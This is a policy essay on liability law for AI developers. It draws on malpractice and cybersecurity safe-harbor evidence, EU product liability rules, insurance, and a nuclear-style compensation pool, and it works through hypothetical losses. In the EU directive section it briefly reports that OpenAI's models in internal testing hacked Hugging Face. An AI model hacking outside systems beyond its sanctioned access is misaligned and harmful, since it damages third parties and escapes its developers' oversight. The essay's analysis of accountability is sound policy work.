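*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) separates two legal changes that other studies had mostly treated alike. Some states limited how much a careless doctor would pay. Others changed what counted as careless by comparing doctors with colleagues nationwide instead of nearby.

The damage caps had no clear effect on five measures of hospital care. The estimated effects were close to zero, and the data ruled out a worsening of more than about 7 percent on any measure.

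Changing the standard had a much larger effect. In states where care had been worse than average, the national standard required doctors to improve. After these states adopted it, deaths from selected conditions fell by about 9 percent, avoidable hospital stays by 22 percent, and preventable complications of childbirth by 42 percent, after allowing for other differences and trends. These states hadn't been catching up before the change, so the new standard is more likely to have been responsible. Where care had been better than average, the standard arguably allowed doctors to do less, but care didn't clearly get worse.

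Frakes and Jena think damage caps matter little because the law usually judges doctors by what other doctors do. If all doctors follow a poor practice, even unlimited damages give them little reason to change it. AI developers could face the same problem if courts judged them mainly by one another's safety frameworks.

This supports the idea that a demanding adequacy assessment could improve safety more than larger damages would. But patients could still sue under the new standard, so the study doesn't show that a standard works without lawsuits. The states had also copied their standard from better hospitals elsewhere, whereas an AI auditor might have no better developer whose practices it could copy.

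### Cybersecurity safe harbors

Some states already protect companies that follow recognized cybersecurity standards. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) explains that if an Ohio company is sued in tort over a data breach for failing to use reasonable security, it can defeat the claim by proving that it created, maintained and complied with a suitable written security program.

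Connecticut and Utah followed in 2021, and Iowa in 2023. Texas added protection for companies with fewer than 250 employees in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) describes other versions that limit damages or protect companies from class actions.

These laws resemble an AI safe harbor more closely than the aviation or malpractice laws do, because a company has to earn its protection. There seems to be no study of whether they reduced breaches. A good study would compare breaches at similar companies in states with and without the laws, and account for breaches that companies hide or fail to notice. Counting the companies that adopted a security program wouldn't be enough, since some would have adopted one anyway.

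The laws still offer some lessons in drafting. In Ohio, a company has to prove in court, after a breach, that it complied, whereas the first version of SB 813 would have accepted a certificate issued beforehand. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Connecticut gives companies only six months to adopt revisions to the standard they follow. That deadline reduces the danger of protecting outdated practices, but AI models change so quickly that even six months might be too long.

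To qualify for protection in Iowa, a company must spend at least as much on its security program as its latest estimate of its "maximum probable loss." Spending is easy to check, but a company can spend a lot on the wrong safeguards. It also calculates the loss itself, so it could reduce the required spending by choosing a low estimate.

### Presumptions, caps and audits as evidence

Legislators can give developers partial protection from lawsuits. SB 813 moved from an affirmative defense to a presumption and then to treating audits as evidence. Legislators could also cap damages.

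Suppose the audit requires only the monitoring, and a presumption of reasonable care halves the victims' chance of winning. The reward program would still save the $2 billion developer $5 million in expected damages and cost $2 million, so the developer would keep it. But for the $800 million developer, the certificate would no longer be worth buying. A presumption reduces care less than complete protection does, but fewer developers would seek it.

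None of the aviation or medical studies tested a presumption. The malpractice research gives some reason to think that a moderate cut in legal risk would do limited harm, and that the audit's standard would matter more. Legislators could reduce the harm by applying the presumption only to precautions the auditor had checked. The presumption would then not help a developer with good monitoring if victims showed that it had ignored reports of flaws.

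A damages cap gives a rich developer the same incentives as a poor one. If a certificate limited damages to $500 million, the $2 billion developer would save only $2.5 million from the reward program. It would still pay $2 million for the program, but not $3 million, even though the program prevents $10 million in losses on average. The malpractice studies are weak evidence that such a cap would be fairly harmless, because most of the caps they examined limited only awards for pain and suffering, and the doctors had insurance. A cap on everything a developer owed would be a much bigger change, and Zabinski and Black's results are a reason to be careful even with narrower caps.

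If an audit counts only as evidence, developers still face the full threat of a lawsuit, so the richer developer has no reason to drop precautions. The weakness of this approach, found in California's law, is that if audits are voluntary, the $800 million developer has little reason to buy the monitoring, because a good report might not save it enough in court.

If the law required the audit and set a demanding standard, that developer would have to buy the monitoring and could still be sued for ignoring other dangers. This is Shavell's combination, and the option closest to what worked in Frakes and Jena's study, where states raised the standard and left patients free to sue. For harms that developers can afford to pay for, it is a better choice than a safe harbor on present evidence. For much larger harms, the standard would have to produce most of the extra care.

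## Who pays when a commitment fails?

A victim who wins in court still has to collect the money. Several companies may share responsibility for the harm, and even together they may not have enough money to pay for it.

### Dividing the loss along the supply chain

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous medical advice before release, but skips the test for one model. A software company fine-tunes that model (trains it further on its own data) to recommend drug doses, then sells it to a hospital. A nurse follows a bad recommendation without the second check that hospital rules require, and a patient suffers $10 million in harm. An auditor had reported that the developer ran all its tests.

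In an American negligence case, a jury might assign 40 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the software company, 20 percent to the hospital and 10 percent to the auditor. The hospital's share includes the nurse's mistake, because employers generally have to pay for what their staff do wrong at work.

Suppose a jury awards a patient $10 million and divides responsibility among four defendants. If all four can pay, the patient gets the full amount however the jury splits it. The rules matter much more if one defendant, a software company responsible for $3 million, is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $10 million from any of the defendants, so the other three cover the missing $3 million. If each defendant owes only its own share, the patient gets $7 million. American states differ on which rule they use, and some mix the two. California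 makes defendants jointly liable for losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

Joint liability protects victims at the expense of the richest defendant, which in AI will often be the developer. The developer therefore has a reason to check what its customers are building, but it might also refuse to sell to small companies that couldn't pay their share.

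Those who submitted comments for NTIA's 2024 report disagreed about who should pay. The software company Salesforce argued that it sells general tools and its customers decide how to use them, so customers know more about the risk to the people affected. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group, wanted to assign liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Under that principle, a different party would be liable for each mistake in the hospital example. Only the developer could have run the missing test before release, only the software company knew how it had changed the model, and only the hospital could make nurses do the second check.

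The Future Society opposed making auditors absolutely liable, because that would assume they can detect risks nobody has seen before. It preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors. Its objection is stronger for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. An auditor that never opened the test log can't blame a novel risk for missing an empty page. (The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from most such claims after a catastrophe.)

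#### Contracts that shift the bill

The companies in the chain usually try to settle these questions in advance. The developer's contract might limit what the developer owes the software company to one year's fees, say $200,000. The software company might also agree to indemnify the developer, meaning it would reimburse any damages the developer had to pay a patient.

Neither clause binds the patient, who never signed the contract and can still sue the developer for the full loss. The clauses determine who bears the loss afterward. If the software company pays the patient $3 million and then finds that the developer caused the whole problem, the software company may get back only $200,000. An indemnity protects the developer only if the company that gave it can pay, so a developer that relied on a promise from a bankrupt customer would have to pay the patient itself.

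Customers who did sign are in a weaker position. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. A large client might negotiate better terms, but an ordinary customer usually has to accept the contract or go elsewhere. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which NTIA cites, proposed legislation to stop software makers with market power from escaping all liability by contract.

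#### Models the developer can't take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault or cut off a dangerous customer. If it publishes the model's weights, it can do neither, because anyone can keep a copy and train away the safeguards.

The developer still chose to publish the weights, and a court could find that choice careless. Suppose the developer had promised to test whether people could easily remove the safeguards, but published without running the test. A victim would have a good argument that the developer should pay for the resulting harm. The argument would be weaker if the model was fairly safe and a later user spent months training it to write malicious software.

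Someone who modifies a published model may be anonymous or have no money. Under joint liability, the developer would then pay for the modifier's share of the loss as well as its own. If each owed only its share, the victim would bear most of the loss. LawAI suggests holding developers strictly liable when criminals misuse published models. This would put the loss on the developer, which could have chosen not to publish, but it would also keep some useful open models from being released. A narrower rule could hold developers strictly liable only for dangers that existed at publication and make modifiers liable for dangers they added, though experts might disagree about which were which.

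### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union will soon answer many of these questions by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires all 27 member states to amend their product liability laws by December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules.

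The directive establishes that software, including AI systems used over the internet, is a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Listing every possible danger in a warning doesn't make an unsafe product acceptable. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for that behavior.

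In the hospital example, the patient could claim the full amount from the software company, which made the finished product, or from the developer, if its model was a defective component. Whichever company paid could then seek a contribution from the other. The patient would have to use other national laws to sue the hospital or the auditor, because the directive covers only companies that make or supply the product.

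A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If no specific product safety rule defines "substantial," the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and create or increase a danger. Training a chatbot to use a company's preferred tone wouldn't qualify, but training it to ignore its safety rules probably would. The company that made the change can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product the change didn't affect. The original developer may also remain liable if it approved the modification.

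The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the original author, is liable for the software's defects. A developer that publishes model weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption. Courts may also have to decide whether a model whose license restricts its use counts as open source.

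#### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test logs, and to present it in a form the injured person can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who can attend a hearing.

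The court must also presume some facts in the victim's favor:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer doesn't disclose the required evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
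| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely |

These are rebuttable presumptions, like the one in SB 813, but they help the victim instead of the developer. The last one could matter most for AI, because a victim would only have to show that a defect in the model was likely, without explaining how a neural network produced a harmful answer.

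Breaking a voluntary safety commitment doesn't trigger a presumption, because the commitment isn't a mandatory safety rule. A published commitment could still help the victim, because courts must consider how a company presented its product, and the commitment could raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect. It could also defeat a defense that the directive normally allows, in which a manufacturer proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer that skipped a promised test couldn't use this defense if the test would have found the defect.

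#### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover property used only for business, or purely financial losses. If an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account, the customer would need a different legal claim.

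Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the directive after OpenAI's models hacked it in July. Companies can't claim under the directive, and it applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into commercial use. The models were still in internal testing.

For the harms it covers, the directive forbids both contract clauses and national laws that limit what a manufacturer owes a victim. A member state therefore couldn't copy the first version of SB 813 or cap a developer's damages for those harms. A larger manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, but the company remains liable to the victim.

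#### Which countries are ready

Few countries appear to have met the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's count from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, bringing the total to at least four. Slovakia and the Netherlands were also aiming for the fall, so the number may be higher. As of December 4, according to Januschewsky, Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but the government hadn't yet sent parliament a bill.

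One private party generally can't sue another under a directive until a country has put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline for doing so, a victim there may have to rely on the old product liability law or try to recover the loss from the government for its delay. The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so the old rules will still govern claims over earlier models.

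The national laws won't be identical either. Reed Smith reports that Finland will deny companies the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will mostly keep it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier to trigger the presumption for cases that are hard to prove. The EU's courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

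#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order AI companies to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It could have helped victims whom the product rules leave out, including businesses and people who had lost only money.

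The European Parliament's internal market committee thought the EU's proposed AI liability law was premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

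Some EU lawmakers want to revive AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new rules in an October debate, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was already enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

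### What insurers will cover

Better rules of evidence can't help a victim collect from a company that has no money. Insurance could, but insurers are wary of AI.

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may be covering AI losses without having charged for them. Starting in January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional AI exclusions. Under the broadest, a general liability policy doesn't cover injuries, property damage or claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

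If the hospital's policy had such an exclusion, the hospital would have to pay its $2 million share itself. A small clinic might be unable to, and the patient would then depend more on the developer for compensation.

Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $1 million accident. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $25 million. But if all the hospitals use the same model, one flaw could cause all 10,000 accidents together. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion, which could bankrupt it.

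#### Policies that come with an audit

Other insurers sell policies that cover AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out if, for example, a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was when the insurer assessed it.

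The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup launched in 2025, combines insurance with an audit. It has written a safety standard for AI agents, and companies have their agents tested against it to qualify for up to $50 million of cover.

An insurer has more reason to audit honestly than an auditor paid only a fee, because the insurer loses money if it misses a problem. But like a judgment-proof developer, an insurer with a $50 million policy limit has no financial reason to look for flaws that would turn a $50 million accident into a $3 billion disaster. Competition could also lead insurers to skip expensive tests, especially if claims are rare.

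#### When developers insure themselves

Frontier developers need far more insurance than these policies offer. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was using some of its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

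A developer can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. A captive can hold money for victims that might otherwise be spent on chips. It doesn't bring in outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers, so a developer that puts $300 million into a captive has $300 million less to pay claims directly. Victims benefit only if the law prevents the developer and its other creditors from taking the money first.

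### The nuclear industry's answer

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst accident a reactor could have, and companies didn't want to build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. It has changed the act several times and, in 2024, extended it to 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | The first $500 million |
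| Payments after the accident | The owners of all large US reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge |
| Cap | No company owes anything more; Congress decides whether to provide additional money | Losses above about $16 billion |

A $3 billion accident would use up the plant's $500 million of insurance, leaving $2.5 billion for the owners of about 95 reactors to pay, or roughly $26 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so the last of the money would arrive in the second year.

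For serious accidents, the act also makes operators give up most of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well as the operator. Victims can therefore collect without first working out whether a valve maker or the plant's owner was to blame.

The act's first layer paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No accident has yet reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly owners would pay for a competitor's disaster. The $16 billion cap could also prove too low, since compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has come to several times that amount.

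#### Copying the model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making frontier AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developers would be liable, not others in the supply chain, and they would have to buy insurance to cover that liability. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, and lobby for stricter safety rules, as they have in nuclear power.

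Making only the developer liable would simplify lawsuits and make insurance easier to price. But a hospital or power company would have less incentive to use AI carefully, unless its contract with the developer made it share the cost.

In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government promise to pay for disasters no insurer could cover, and charge developers a fee that reflects the risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. The fees would help pay for safety research. For the worst disasters, the fee might do more good than the promise, since it would make dangerous development more expensive before any disaster happened. The plan's weakness is that developers would have a strong financial interest in the experts' answers.

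The second layer of Price-Anderson would be hard to copy for AI. Its cost is spread over dozens of reactors that do much the same thing and answer to the same regulator. If the AI industry had five very large developers, a $15 billion pool would need $3 billion from each. A catastrophe might also cause investors to abandon the whole industry just when the surviving companies had to pay into the pool.

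### A $3 billion loss, step by step

Suppose a developer promises to test whether its models send dangerous commands to industrial equipment, but skips the test for one release. A power company runs an agent on that release, and the agent sends a surge through the local grid. The surge damages 30,000 homes and small businesses at a cost of $100,000 each, or $3 billion in total.

To keep the comparison simple, assume that the power company did nothing wrong, the insurer pays in full, and there are no legal fees. The developer can pay $1.2 billion itself, and its insurance covers another $300 million. Even if the victims win everything they ask for, they will be $1.5 billion short.

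If the developer has a certificate that creates a presumption of reasonable care, the victims have to rebut that presumption. The skipped test is excellent evidence, but they first have to find out about it. They also have to show that the test would have caught the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. If they fail, the developer pays nothing and the victims bear the whole $3 billion loss. If they succeed, each victim recovers $50,000 of a $100,000 loss.

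Under ordinary negligence, the victims have to prove almost the same things, but no certificate counts against them. They might find it easier to get a lawyer and a reasonable settlement, though the most they can collect is still $1.5 billion.

If the law requires audits, backs them with fines and preserves lawsuits, the victims may learn of the missing test from a published report. But once the harm has happened, a fine competes with them for the same money. Under the FRONTIER Act, 60 days of violation could cost $60 million. If the government collected that first, the victims could get at most $1.44 billion. (If the developer were liquidated in bankruptcy, US law would generally pay the victims before the fine.)

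Under strict liability, the victims no longer have to show that the missing test would have caught the fault, but they would still be $1.5 billion short of the full $3 billion. If an industry pool covers the shortfall, four other developers pay $375 million each.

The chances of winning in this table are invented, but they show how the rules might compare:

| Rules | Chance that victims win | What they receive if they win | Average recovery |
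|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | 40% | $1.5 billion | $600 million |
| Ordinary negligence | 60% | $1.5 billion | $900 million |
| Fines with lawsuits preserved | 80% | $1.44 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Strict liability, no pool | 95% | $1.5 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Strict liability with an industry pool | 95% | $3 billion | $2.85 billion |

Changing the rules of proof greatly affects whether victims collect anything, but only the pool gets them more than $1.5 billion. Under the other rules, homeowners would have to cover the unpaid half some other way. Some would claim on their own insurance, and insurers would eventually pass the cost on to their customers through higher premiums. Others would go into debt or rely on government aid.

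The power company could also have to pay. Suppose a jury finds it 10 percent at fault, and it can afford $400 million. If it owes only its share, it pays $300 million and the shortfall is $1.2 billion. Under joint liability, the victims can collect all $400 million, which reduces the shortfall to $1.1 billion, but the power company pays $100 million more than its share because the developer ran out of money.

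### Choices in designing the scheme

#### Caps

A cap makes liability easier to insure, because an insurer knows the most it could lose. But a cap can also protect a careless company at its victims' expense. If the law capped liability at $500 million, the developer in the example would keep at least $700 million, and its victims would bear $2.5 billion in uncompensated losses.

It would be better to cap what other companies owe through the pool but not the liability of the developer that caused the harm. The other developers could then plan for the most they might owe, while the careless one could still lose all its assets. The scheme also has to settle what happens above the cap. Price-Anderson leaves that to Congress, so victims of the worst accidents would have to wait for a vote.

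#### Compulsory cover

A legislature could require every frontier developer to have $3 billion available before it releases a model. This would fix the shortfall in the example without asking competitors for anything. But if the largest developers struggled to buy more than $300 million of insurance in 2025, a $3 billion requirement might in effect ban new releases. Some people would welcome that because they think a company shouldn't take risks nobody will insure. Others would object that it gives a monopoly to the richest companies, which could set aside their own money when smaller competitors couldn't.

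Legislators could reduce this problem by accepting reserved cash or a guarantee from a wealthy investor in place of insurance. They could also start with a smaller amount and raise it as the market grew. Linking the amount to a model's dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, would spare harmless products, though it would give developers another reason not to look for those capabilities.

#### Who funds the pool

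If developers pay only after an accident, they can use the money in the meantime, but they may not have it when it is owed. A fund built in advance is safer for victims. If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, the fund would hold $1.5 billion after three years, enough to cover the shortfall in the example. An accident in the first year would still leave victims $1 billion short, so the fund would need permission to borrow or to demand extra payments.

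The EU's directive already lets countries set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of companies that have gone bankrupt. Taxpayers could still cover, as a last resort, losses from disasters that exceed what the industry can pay. But if developers pay nothing for that protection, it subsidizes taking large risks.

The rules also have to define who counts as a member. A foreign developer that publishes its weights for free might never contribute, even if its model causes the next accident. Developers that sell access to their models would then pay for harm caused by a competitor that contributed nothing.

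#### Whether careful firms should pay for careless ones

A pool can reduce what a careless developer pays for an accident. Price-Anderson charges every reactor owner the same amount after an accident, including the owner whose reactor caused it. If a pool of five AI developers copied that rule, the insurer in the example would pay the first $300 million, and each developer would pay $540 million of the remaining $2.7 billion. The developer that skipped the test would keep $660 million, while the four that ran theirs would pay $2.16 billion between them.

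Making the responsible developer pay first, until it runs out of money, reduces what each of the others owes to $375 million. That is still a lot to ask of a company that did nothing wrong. The justification is that otherwise the loss would fall on 30,000 households and businesses that had even less control over the developer and never profited from AI.

Competitors might also help prevent some of these accidents. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies created an organization to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one plant could hurt every company. AI developers that shared a pool would have a similar reason to want strict audits of their rivals. They could exchange warnings and charge a member more if it had a poor adequacy assessment. In the example, a rival that stood to lose $375 million would have good reason to ask for the missing test result before the model was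 released.
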